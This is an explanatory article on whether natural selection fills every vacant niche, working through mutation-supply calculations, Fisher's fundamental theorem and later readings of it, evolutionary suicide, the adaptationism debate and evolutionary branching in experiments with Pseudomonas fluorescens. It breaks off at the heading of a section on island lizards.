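# Does evolution fill every niche? Natural selection as an optimiser and the limits of the "life will find a way" argument

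## What does the "life will find a way" argument claim?

"Life finds a way", a line from the film *Jurassic Park* (1993), has become shorthand for the claim that if a way of living is possible, natural selection will eventually produce an organism that lives that way. People often add that any way of living that no organism has adopted must be impossible or not worthwhile. Both claims appear in discussions of engineered organisms, extraterrestrial life and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They are primarily claims about evolutionary biology, which has the terms to state them precisely and some of the measurements needed to check them.

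In the film *Jurassic Park*, a company clones dinosaurs and makes every animal female so that none can breed. The chaos theorist Ian Malcolm doubts that this will work and, as No Film School's *Beyond the Iconic Line* recounts, ends the discussion by saying that "life finds a way". In Michael Crichton's novel, the same character says of the history of evolution that "life escapes all barriers". Malcolm turns out to be right about the dinosaurs, though evolution has little to do with it. In dialogue that Shmoop reprints, the palaeontologist Alan Grant explains the breeding by recalling that some West African frogs change sex in a single-sex environment. The dinosaurs used an existing ability, so no new mutation had to arise and spread.

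Scientists use the phrase in a more technical sense. Aguirre (2022), in *Life finds a way*, a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, argued that in realistic models evolution can reach the fittest forms from almost any starting point without passing through worse ones. According to a review by Leon (2019) for the bookseller NHBS, a book of the same title by the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner starts from the problem that the steps from a mediocre solution to a superior one usually do lead through worse ones. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* used the phrase for an experiment by Wagner's group on antibiotic resistance, and cautioned that the result covered a single environment. All three concern whether a population can get from one design to another by small changes, which is only part of what evolution would need to fill every niche.

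### Two arguments in opposite directions

The forward argument is that an open niche will come to be occupied. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that life on Earth seems to have adapted so as to "fill every ecological niche it could". He reasoned that it takes only a few individuals of one species to try a new niche, even if all other life stays away, and that success can richly reward the mutations that encourage such attempts. He expected the same process to carry humanity's descendants to other planets and then to other stars.

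The backward argument starts from an absence and infers a reason for it. For instance, microbes break down most commercial chemicals but very little PFAS, a large family of industrial compounds rich in carbon–fluorine bonds. Many researchers conclude that the bonds are too strong for enzymes to break. Wackett (2024), in *Evolutionary obstacles and not C–F bond strength make PFAS persistent*, disputes this inference. Three known bacterial enzymes remove both fluorine atoms from difluoroacetate, and they work about as fast on it as on the related compound with one fluorine and a weaker bond. Wackett attributes the persistence of PFAS to evolutionary obstacles, including the small amount of energy a microbe could extract and the toxic fluoride it would release inside itself. The article is an opinion piece, and the complete pathway it sketches for digesting one common PFAS compound is hypothetical.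 But the scarcity of microbes that digest PFAS is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is correct.

The backward argument has a logical weakness. It reverses the forward argument: if certain conditions together guarantee an occupant, a missing occupant shows that at least one condition failed, but not which one. Anyone who concludes that the occupant is impossible or worthless has to rule out a blocked route, a shortage of time and bad luck. Hanson's essay, which uses both arguments, is an example. From a universe that looks dead, Hanson inferred that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be very improbable, which is different from saying that such a civilisation is impossible or that nobody would want one.

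### One bacterium and a new food

In a simple example, a population of bacteria lives in a pond on one kind of sugar. A second compound begins to wash in, and none of the cells can digest it.

A *niche* is a combination of conditions and resources that would let a population sustain itself. The niche is *vacant* as long as some feasible organism could live on the new compound but none does. An *incumbent* is a species that already uses a resource.

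One cell then divides with a copying error in its genetic material, a *mutation*, that alters an enzyme so that it digests the compound. The mutant has a new *genotype* (the heritable genetic material that specifies an organism) and gets a little more food. The extra food raises its *fitness*, which is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment, usually measured relative to other types. If an ordinary cell leaves one descendant on average and the mutant leaves 1 + s, s is the mutant's selective advantage. *Natural selection* is the tendency of fitter types to make up a growing share of the population.

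Chance, as well as selection, affects whether a mutation spreads. The single mutant cell may die before it divides, for reasons unrelated to its enzyme. Biologists call such random change in the frequency of types *genetic drift*. Drift is stronger in smaller populations, but even in a huge population it can eliminate any new type, because the type starts as one individual. A new type has reached *establishment* once it is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it.

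Biologists describe longer routes using the *fitness landscape*, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It assigns a fitness to every genotype and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours, so fitness can be pictured as height on a map. A *local peak* is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, whether or not a higher peak exists elsewhere. A *fitness valley* is a set of less fit intermediates that separates a population from a fitter genotype. An *accessible path* is a series of single mutations, each of which raises fitness. The landscape depends on the environment as well as the species, so when the new compound reaches the pond, the genotypes that can digest it become fitter even though no gene has changed.

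Landscapes become rugged through *epistasis*, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Suppose that the altered enzyme is useful only in cells with a transporter that carries the compound through the membrane, and is otherwise a waste of material. The mutation then helps cells that have the transporter and harms those that don't. This is *sign epistasis*, and it makes the order of mutations matter. A landscape's *navigability* is how easily an evolving population can reach high-fitness genotypes. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, that there is no single agreed measure of navigability.

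### What the forward argument takes for granted

The prediction that something will come to eat the new compound rests on six premises.

1. The niche exists before its occupant. This looks safe for a chemical in a pond, though biologists disagree about whether it holds for niches in general.
2. Some lineage is near enough in genotype. A bacterium with an enzyme that already acts weakly on the compound may be one mutation away, and a bacterium without one may be dozens away.
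3. Selection does not block the route. If the first steps lower fitness, selection removes the very mutants that could have gone further, and the population faces a fitness valley.
4. Enough mutants arise in the time available.
5. Incumbents do not exclude the newcomer. If another species already digests the compound efficiently, it may leave too little for a clumsy beginner.
6. The niche lasts long enough. A compound that washes in for one season may be gone before any lineage can live on it.

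Laboratory work shows how quickly a niche can fill when these premises hold. In *Enzyme promiscuity shapes adaptation to novel growth substrates*, Guzmán, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* seven foods it could not grow on. They first kept the cells alive on a mixture of the new food and glycerol, which the bacterium can use, and then weaned them off the glycerol. The bacteria adapted to five of the seven, in some cases after only about 20 generations. When the researchers put individual mutations into the ancestral strain, a single mutation was enough for growth on each of three foods. For a fourth, the sugar D-2-deoxyribose, neither of the two mutations they tested was enough alone.

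The experiment was designed to favour the bacteria. The researchers chose foods on which, according to a computer model of the cell's metabolism, the bacteria could grow if an existing enzyme catalysed one extra reaction, so a suitable genotype should have been close to the existing one. The flasks held no rival species, and the supply of food did not run out. Even so, the bacteria did not evolve to grow on D-tartrate or ethylene glycol. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too short, or that these foods require several mutations or adaptation in stages.

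Outside the laboratory, microbes took decades to fill the niche created by the herbicide atrazine. Farmers have used atrazine since the 1950s, and *The Discovery of N 2,N 2‑Dimethylguanine Hydrolases Unravels General Molecular Principles* reports that the first bacterium able to break it down completely was identified in the 1990s. Wackett explains that atrazine is worth breaking down because each molecule contains five nitrogen atoms, nitrogen is scarce in many soils, and none of the breakdown products is toxic. The first step required only a series of point mutations in an existing enzyme, although several further genes had to come together to complete the pathway. Living on PFAS is harder. A microbe must bring the compound into the cell, make the right enzymes, cut many carbon–fluorine bonds and then draw energy from what remains, and the common compound PFOA would release 15 fluoride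 ions per molecule. Enzymes can break some of these bonds, but it is unclear whether existing genotypes are close enough to one that could live on PFAS, or whether each step towards it would raise fitness.

### How long does a niche stay empty?

The premise about the supply of mutants has a simple mathematical form. Let Λ, the *founding rate*, be the rate at which lineages arise that can establish themselves in a given niche. If Λ is constant and small, the chance that no such lineage arises in one generation is about 1 − Λ, and the chance that none arises in T generations is about exp(−ΛT). The probability that a lineage has founded the niche by time T is therefore

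P = 1 − exp(−ΛT),

and the average wait is 1/Λ. Hanson makes the same assumption about "trial and error" steps in evolution, in which failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow.

For a niche that one beneficial mutation opens up, in a haploid organism (one with a single copy of each gene), population genetics supplies the founding rate:

Λ ≈ N × μ × p.

N is the population size, μ is the rate per individual per generation at which the mutation arises, and p is the chance that a new mutant escapes drift and establishes itself. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) derives p ≈ 2s for a small selective advantage s in the standard Wright–Fisher model, where each generation entirely replaces the last. In the pond, suppose μ = 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.05. Then p is about 0.1, so about nine in ten mutants that could have lived on the new food die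 out by chance.

| Population size N | Founding rate Λ per generation | Average wait | Chance of a founder within 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.1 | 10 generations | almost 100% |
| 10⁷ | 0.001 | 1,000 generations | 63% |
| 10⁴ | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 generations | 0.1% |

A millilitre of dense laboratory culture holds about 10⁹ bacteria. If they divide once an hour, the average wait for the beneficial mutation is less than half a day. For 10⁴ bacteria dividing at the same rate, with the same food and the same advantage from the mutation, the average wait is more than a century.

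The inputs are realistic but somewhat generous. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* estimates the mutation rate of *E. coli* at 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per base pair per generation, so μ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to roughly ten positions where a mutation would suffice. Selective advantages in experiments with bacteria are typically between 0.01 and 0.05, according to Park and colleagues. An advantage of 0.01 would make every wait in the table five times longer.

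The chance of establishment, p, depends on how evenly individuals reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves for a broad class of models that p is about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. That variance is close to 1 in the Wright–Fisher model. If a few lucky cells leave most of the descendants and the variance is 4, the ten generations become forty. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) shows that p can also exceed 2s in populations of intermediate size when the mutant enlarges the whole population, as it might by releasing an enzyme that digests food outside the cell and so feeds its neighbours too.

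Filling a niche also takes time after the founder appears. Desai and Fisher calculate in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* that a mutant type becomes established at around 1/s copies, or 20 cells in the pond, and then takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to become a large part of the population. With 10⁹ bacteria, that is about 350 generations, far longer than the wait for the founder. With 10⁴, it is about 125 generations, which adds little to the million-generation wait for the founder.

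If the founding rate falls fast enough, a founder may never appear, even given unlimited time. When the rate changes, ΛT is replaced by the area under the curve of Λ against time, which *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* uses to calculate the chance that a mutation saves a declining population. Suppose the pond starts with 10⁷ bacteria and loses 1% of them every generation, while μ and p stay the same. The founding rate starts at 0.001 and shrinks with the population, so the area under the curve never exceeds 0.1. The chance that a founder ever appears is therefore under 10%.

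"Given enough time" is thus a claim about the size of ΛT, which biologists can check wherever they can estimate the population, the mutation rate and the advantage. ΛT also determines how strong the backward argument is, because exp(−ΛT) is the chance that a usable niche is still empty. When ΛT is 5, that chance is below 1%, so an empty niche is good evidence that something other than time is missing. When ΛT is 0.01, the chance is about 99%, so an empty niche is only weak evidence of this.

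## In what sense does natural selection optimise?

In the pond, a better type spread once it had escaped chance loss, and the population improved. Biologists can prove that selection improves a population under certain assumptions, but those assumptions often don't hold in nature. Because selection does not always improve a population, we cannot rely on it to fit a population to new ways of living.

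### Where mean fitness must rise

Suppose the pond holds several types of bacteria, each of which breeds true. A cell of type i multiplies at a constant rate fᵢ, and this growth rate serves as its fitness. Let xᵢ be the fraction of the population that belongs to type i. The mean fitness f̄ is the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all types, and the population as a whole grows at rate f̄. A type's share therefore grows only if the type outgrows the population. The exact relation, which Baez derives in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), is the *replicator equation*:

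dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

As long as each type's fitness is constant, mean fitness can change only because the shares change. So

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt = Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄².

The last expression is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance of a cell's fitness from the mean. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it rises as long as the types differ in fitness. With separate generations instead of continuous growth, the rise per generation is the variance divided by the mean fitness, according to *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025).

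Suppose ordinary cells grow at a rate of 1 per generation and mutants that digest the new compound grow at 1.05. When the two are equally common, the variance is 0.05² × 0.5 × 0.5, so mean fitness rises by 0.000625 per generation. When mutants make up only 1% of the population, it rises about 25 times more slowly. Without mutants it does not rise at all, however much of the compound the pond contains, because the equation multiplies each type's advantage by its share. Krug (2018) notes in *Population Genetics and Evolution* that selection in this model ends once the fittest type has taken over. That type is the fittest of those present at the start, which may be far from the fittest possible.

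### Fisher's theorem and Price's reading of it

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a much more general claim, his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate of increase in an organism's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. The theorem and Wright's picture of populations climbing a landscape encouraged the view that natural selection is a process that maximises fitness, which *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) describes as the layman's understanding.

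The difficulty is that fitnesses change. A cell's growth rate may depend on which other cells are around, and then mean fitness changes for two reasons:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt + Σ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt.

Baez proves that the first term equals the variance in fitness even when fitnesses change. The second term is the effect of changes in the fitnesses themselves. It can be positive or negative, and it can outweigh the first.

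For forty years many geneticists thought that Fisher had overlooked this. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that the theorem was correct because it described only part of the change in mean fitness, but that Fisher had explained it incomprehensibly. *Alleles* are the alternative versions of a gene, and an allele's average effect is roughly the change in fitness from giving a random individual one more copy of it. Price's version of the theorem gives the change in mean fitness that the actual change in allele frequencies would produce if every average effect stayed fixed. This equals the *additive genetic variance*, the part of the variance in fitness that the separate effects of alleles account for. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the "environment", in which he included the climate, crowding, other species and even interactions between an organism's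 own genes.

On this reading, the theorem is true for almost any population, but it does not guarantee that mean fitness will rise. Selection improves a species' fitness for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier", in Price's words, and the conditions then change. Price thought that mean fitness, measured by a fixed standard, was about as likely to fall as to rise. Fisher saw little of interest in the total change, because a species whose mean growth rate stayed well above zero would overrun the earth, and one whose rate stayed well below zero would die out.

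Biologists still disagree about whether the partial change should be called the effect of natural selection. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) follows Fisher in attributing the partial change to selection and the rest to the environment. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2015), because average effects often depend on how common each allele is. By changing allele frequencies, selection also changes the average effects, so it causes some of the change that Fisher left out. Birch's argument is stronger, at least for predicting how a population will evolve, because a prediction needs the total change. The biologist Alan Grafen derives a formula for the total change in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, adding terms for crowding, a deteriorating environment, stabilising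 selection and new mutations.

### When selection makes a population worse off

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, shows how large the neglected term can be. Organisms meet in pairs at random, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector that meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the payoffs are growth rates and a fraction x of the population cooperates, then

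- a cooperator's fitness is 3x;
- a defector's fitness is 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x;
- mean fitness is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x².

Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, by 1 + x. Once a few defectors appear among cooperators, selection replaces all the cooperators, and mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. No drift, mutation or outside disturbance contributes to the fall. When half the population cooperates, the variance term alone would raise mean fitness at a rate of 0.56. But cooperators are becoming rarer, which lowers the payoff of both types and contributes −1.31 to the rate. Together, the two effects make mean fitness fall at a rate of 0.75.

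The population can even die out. Suppose every organism also has a death rate of 2. The replicator equation depends only on differences in fitness, so selection proceeds as before, but the population's net growth rate falls from +1 to −1, turning negative when cooperators drop below about 38% of the population. Biologists call it *evolutionary suicide* when a population adapts in a way that destroys its own ability to persist.

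*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil* describes a more realistic version. Soil microbes release enzymes that break organic matter down into food that any nearby cell can absorb. In a large, isolated and well-mixed population, a mutant that spends less on enzymes always grows faster than its neighbours, so enzyme production declines until the population can no longer feed itself. In small populations, drift sometimes preserves the producers.

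These are models, and there is little direct evidence. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model, but few researchers have looked for it in real organisms. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions some related cases, such as large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. Selection may favour these traits in individuals even though they make the species more likely to go extinct. A higher risk of extinction is weaker evidence than observing a population die out because of its own adaptation. Still, if evolutionary suicide does occur in nature, selection can empty an occupied niche.

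### Interacting genes

Mean fitness can also fall when every genotype has a constant fitness. The proof for the pond assumed that offspring inherit their parent's whole genotype, as they do in bacteria that reproduce by dividing, but sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. Mean fitness still rises reliably if only one gene matters, mating is random, and fitness differences affect only survival. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that this guarantee fails when two genes interact. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists Moran's three results: allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness, populations do not in general come to rest where mean fitness is at a peak, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

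A simplified example shows the first and third results. Haploid organisms carry allele A or a at one gene and allele B or b at another. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If its members mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, a quarter of their offspring are mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 0.875 even though every allele is as common as before.

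Moran's second result is more damaging to the image of a landscape, because it shows that a population can stop on what would be a slope. A population stuck on a local peak has at least climbed to it, and later sections discuss how populations might leave such peaks. In *Fitness maximization*, a companion to the 2015 article, Birch combines Moran's result with Fisher's theorem in a picture where selection pushes the population uphill "with one hand while it reshapes the landscape with the other".

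### Advantages too small for selection

The replicator equation describes an infinite population. In a finite one, drift also limits how finely selection can tune an organism, even long after a founder has established itself in a niche. Krug shows that selection dominates drift only when a mutation's advantage s is much larger than 1/N. When s is below about 1/N, chance mostly determines the mutation's fate.

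The relevant N is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. *Longevity and the drift barrier* puts it at about 10,400 for humans and 580,000 for house mice. By Krug's formula for haploid organisms, in a population of 10,400, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 is about 95% as likely to spread to every individual as a neutral mutation (one with no effect on fitness). In a population of 580,000, it is less than 2% as likely. A mutation that raises fitness by the same amount is only 5% more likely to spread than a neutral one in the smaller population, and almost six times as likely in the larger.

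Geneticists call this limit the *drift barrier*, and *GTDrift* reports that comparisons of genomes support it for several traits and groups of species. For instance, *Half a Century of Controversy* notes that promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, have stayed similar across distantly related rodents but have decayed quickly in primates, whose populations are smaller. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* calculates that two populations under identical selection and mutation can also differ in their average visible traits just because one is larger. A biologist who attributes every such difference to different ways of life will therefore sometimes mistake the effects of drift for adaptation.

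### Birch's four kinds of maximisation

People who say that selection maximises fitness may mean any of several things. Birch separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about which direction it moves in, and claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individuals.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards higher mean fitness |
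| Fitness of individuals | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest feasible *phenotype* (set of observable traits) | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

None of the four claims implies another, and Birch argues that none holds universally. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Moran's models are counterexamples to MAX-A and MAX-B. Selection that depends on how common each type is can even keep a population at a fitness minimum, where it may split in two.

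MAX-C fits the Prisoner's Dilemma better. When everyone defects, a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1, so each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. It is a much weaker kind of optimum than the word usually suggests, since every organism would be better off if they all cooperated.

Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case for MAX-C. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are the fittest, but their children do not all inherit exactly one copy. If everyone had one copy, on average a quarter of the children would have none and a quarter would have two. Selection therefore leads to a stable mixture of people with no copies, one copy and two copies. This mixture maximises mean fitness, but many individuals have a phenotype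 far from the best.

Birch discusses the biologist Peter Hammerstein's reply to such cases under the name "streetcar theory". A population is like a streetcar that makes temporary stops, each determined by genetic details. Sooner or later a mutation removes the obstacle, for example by protecting against malaria without causing disease, and the streetcar moves on. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium. This rescues a long-run version of MAX-C, provided that the right mutations occur and selection keeps favouring the same thing in the meantime. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whom Birch quotes, doubted that the second condition holds for short-lived conflicts, and gave "a newly colonized niche" as an example. They expected a population there to sit near a short-term equilibrium, which need not be optimal, so the streetcar theory is weakest for populations that have only just begun a new way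 of life.

MAX-D fails if evolution cycles. When three strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, each spreads in turn until the next replaces it. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that mean fitness can rise and fall during such a cycle while its average over time stays the same.

### Grafen's case for the optimiser

Many ecologists would find all this irrelevant. They study how long a bird should search for food or how many eggs it should lay, and get good predictions by assuming that animals behave as if trying to maximise their fitness. Anyone who rejects maximisation altogether has to explain why this assumption works, and why eyes and wings look so well designed. In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen tries to give the assumption a mathematical foundation.

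In the boldest version of his claim, which Birch quotes, Grafen says that whenever selection changes gene frequencies, it shifts them towards higher inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness* counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Grafen adds that if a population is at equilibrium and no feasible mutation could spread in it, every individual acts so as to maximise its inclusive fitness. If this is right, a biologist can work out what an animal should do without knowing anything about the genes involved.

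The support comes from four proved links between gene frequencies and a list of feasible phenotypes:

1. If every individual has the best phenotype on the list, there are no heritable differences for selection to act on, and no phenotype on the list would spread if it were introduced.
2. If all individuals are equally far from the best, there are still no differences to act on, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared.
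3. If individuals differ in fitness, every gene frequency changes by an amount equal to its covariance with fitness, that is, by how closely carrying the gene goes together with leaving more offspring.
4. If there is nothing to act on and nothing on the list would spread, every individual has the best phenotype.

The second link describes the pond before the first mutant. A population can be entirely uniform and show no sign of selection even when a much better way of living is available to it. Grafen's mathematics allows for vacant niches, but it cannot be used to work out how long they last because it assumes that there are no mutations.

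Birch accepts the four links as mathematics but denies that they establish maximisation. A population in which everyone carries one copy of the sickle-cell allele meets the conditions of the fourth link, because everyone is equally fit and has the best phenotype. One generation later, half the population lacks that phenotype. The third link holds at every moment of a rock-paper-scissors cycle, although the cycle never reaches an optimum. Grafen has acknowledged the sickle-cell problem. In the companion article, Birch suggests a more generous interpretation, on which Grafen has defined a special kind of equilibrium where phenotypes are optimal. Whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria remains open.

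Birch proposes looking for the conditions under which natural selection optimises. Some traits come close to the best feasible design, so those conditions must sometimes hold, and biologists can try to find out which ones held in a given case. Assuming optimality is a good way to produce hypotheses about a trait, but biologists still need to check them against the trait's genetics. This approach fits the evidence better than treating optimisation as a universal law or rejecting it altogether.

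### The adaptationism debate

The argument about mathematics is part of a wider one about how much selection explains in biology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the "adaptationist programme", the habit of assuming that selection shaped every feature of an organism for its current use. They wanted biologists to give more weight to history, genetic drift and the way bodies develop.

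The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes three positions that critics and defenders had conflated. *Empirical adaptationism* is the claim that selection can explain most traits almost by itself. *Explanatory adaptationism* is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the central question of biology and that selection answers it. *Methodological adaptationism* is the policy of looking for adaptations first, even if many traits turn out not to be adaptations. A biologist can hold any one of these positions without the others.

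The empirical claim is testable in principle. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed comparing two models of each trait, one with selection alone and one that adds influences such as drift and genetic constraints. If the selection-only model predicts the trait accurately, and equally well for different individuals in the population, selection is a sufficient explanation. Repeating this for many traits would show how often selection is enough. When Orzack and Sober searched the literature, however, they found only four analyses with the measurements the test requires.

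The answer may also depend on how closely one looks. The encyclopedia reports Jon Wilkins and Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that adaptationism suits a fine-grained view, in which most populations sit on or near one of a few local peaks. On a coarser view, much of the range of imaginable bodies is empty, often because of constraints. Both halves of the "life will find a way" argument mostly concern this coarser view.

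More recently, Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that only the explanatory kind exists, because the other two depend on it. Suppose that drift carries a small group across a fitness valley and selection then spreads the new trait through the whole species. Orzack and Sober's test would count selection as a sufficient explanation. Selection explains why the trait replaced the alternatives that were present, but not how the trait became available. Anyone who says without qualification that selection explains the trait has decided that the question that matters is why it replaced the alternatives, and that decision is explanatory adaptationism. Novick treats the methodological kind similarly, arguing that looking for adaptations first is the best way to start only if one most wants to find adaptations.

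Part of this conclusion follows from a definition. Novick requires anything called adaptationism to rule out its rivals, such as *structuralism*, the view that the rules of development explain which forms are possible. A more modest claim, for instance that selection usually picks the best of the available variants, passes Orzack and Sober's kind of test without ruling out structuralism. Novick agrees that such claims can be true but doesn't count them as adaptationism, though a defender could reasonably do so.

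Novick's distinction between the two questions is useful whatever one calls the positions. In the backward argument, one starts from a way of living that no organism has and tries to explain its absence. A model that compares only the available variants cannot explain it, however strong the evidence that selection picks the best of them, because the missing organism was never one of those variants.

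### Improvement without a target

Natural selection optimises in a local sense. Among existing heritable types, it tends to increase the frequency of those that reproduce faster under present conditions, as long as the difference is large enough to overcome drift. Over many generations, with new mutations and a steady environment, this can produce very good designs. But selection does not direct a population towards unused resources.

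Suppose the pond's new compound could eventually feed ten times as many bacteria as the sugar does, but the first crude version of the enzyme reduces a cell's growth by a net 2%. Selection removes the mutant as it would any other with a 2% disadvantage, however much food is left uneaten. If instead the enzyme increases growth by a net 2% but releases a poison that builds up slowly and harms all cells equally, the mutant will spread unless it is first lost to drift, even if the poison later kills everything in the pond.

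## When do populations fill open niches quickly?

Selection favours the first organisms that manage to exploit an unused resource, though it cannot steer a population towards one. In the pond, ordinary cells share the sugar with millions of competitors, while a mutant that can digest the new compound has that compound to itself, so even an inefficient enzyme may be an advantage. As the mutants multiply, they begin to compete with one another and their advantage shrinks. Biologists call this *negative frequency-dependent selection*, meaning that a type is fitter when it is rare. It is the best reason to expect open niches to fill, because an organism gains more by leaving its old niche as that niche becomes more crowded.

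### How competition can split a population

Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, made this idea precise. Their central quantity is *invasion fitness*, r(y, x), the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant with trait y in the environment that an established population with trait x has created. By the time the mutant arrives, the resident population has stopped growing, so r(x, x) = 0. The mutant can spread if r(y, x) is positive, unless chance eliminates it, and dies out if r(y, x) is negative. When r(y, x) and r(x, y) are both positive, each type can grow when it is rare among the other, and the two coexist.

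In their worked example, organisms live in three equally large patches. The trait might be the size of a bird's beak, and the patches might differ in the size of their seeds. Young birds land in patches at random. Their chance of surviving in a patch follows a bell curve of width σ around the best trait for that patch, and the survivors then compete for a fixed number of places. The best traits are −d, 0 and d. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the chances of survival in the three patches, the number of rare mutants multiplies each generation by

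R = ⅓ × [f₁(y)/f₁(x) + f₂(y)/f₂(x) + f₃(y)/f₃(x)],

and r(y, x) is the logarithm of R. Mutants slightly closer to 0 than the residents can always invade, so the population evolves into a generalist with trait 0. What happens next depends on how much the patches differ. The table shows how well a mutant with trait 0.5σ survives in each patch, relative to the generalist.

| Best traits in the outer patches | Nearer outer patch | Middle patch | Farther outer patch | R |
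|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±σ | 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| ±1.5σ | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1.06 |

When the patches are similar, the mutant loses more than it gains and dies out. When they are less similar, its gain in one outer patch outweighs its losses in the other two, and it increases by about 6% per generation. A mutant with trait −0.5σ does equally well by gaining in the opposite outer patch. The outcome changes at d ≈ 1.22σ. Above that value, selection first brings the population to trait 0 and then favours every nearby mutant over the residents. Two types form, and they move apart because only mutants more extreme than both can now spread. Geritz and colleagues call this *evolutionary branching*.

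If d is above 2.10σ, one of the two types splits again and each patch ends up with its own specialist. When d is between 1.93σ and 2.10σ, three types could coexist stably, but a population that starts with one type and evolves by small steps stops at two.

The number of coexisting types also cannot exceed the number of separate factors that limit their growth, such as different foods. If all the organisms compete for a single resource, branching cannot happen. The model also assumes asexual reproduction. In a sexual population, interbreeding would keep producing the intermediates that selection removes, so a lasting split requires something that stops the two groups from mating with each other. The necessary selection against intermediates does seem common. *Widespread disruptive selection in the wild is associated with intense resource competition* (2012) cites analyses suggesting that it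 may be at least as frequent as selection in favour of intermediates.

### Bacteria in still and shaken vials

The best-known laboratory demonstration uses the soil and plant bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In 1998, two biologists at Oxford reported founding identical populations from single cells in small vials of broth. They left some vials standing and shook the others. In a still vial, oxygen runs low beneath the surface, so living conditions vary with depth. Shaking removes these differences without changing the food.

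Within three days, the still vials held several visibly different types of bacteria, and the variety lasted for the ten days of the experiment. The shaken vials showed no such variety. The same three main types appeared in every still vial. *Smooth* cells resemble the ancestor and live in the broth. *Wrinkly spreaders* stick together in a mat at the surface, where they have both oxygen and food. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reports later work showing that the third type, *fuzzy spreaders*, forms rafts at the surface, which collapse and then form again. The researchers who ran the experiment had thought this type lived at the bottom.

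The researchers also tested whether rarity was an advantage by introducing each type into a population of each other type, at about one cell per hundred. Over a week, the rare type increased its share in five of the six pairings. The exception was fuzzy spreaders among wrinkly ones. Wrinkly spreaders lose their advantage when they become common because the mat grows too heavy and sinks. When the researchers moved samples from the diverse populations into shaken vials, most of the variety disappeared.

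This is one of the cleanest demonstrations of the forward argument in biology, because the populations differed only in whether extra niches were available. It also complicates the premise that a niche exists before its occupant. Howells, Sezmis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* that the founding cells help to create the oxygen gradient by using up oxygen. Living at the surface therefore becomes an advantage partly because the ancestors deplete the oxygen in the broth.

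### The same lizards on four islands

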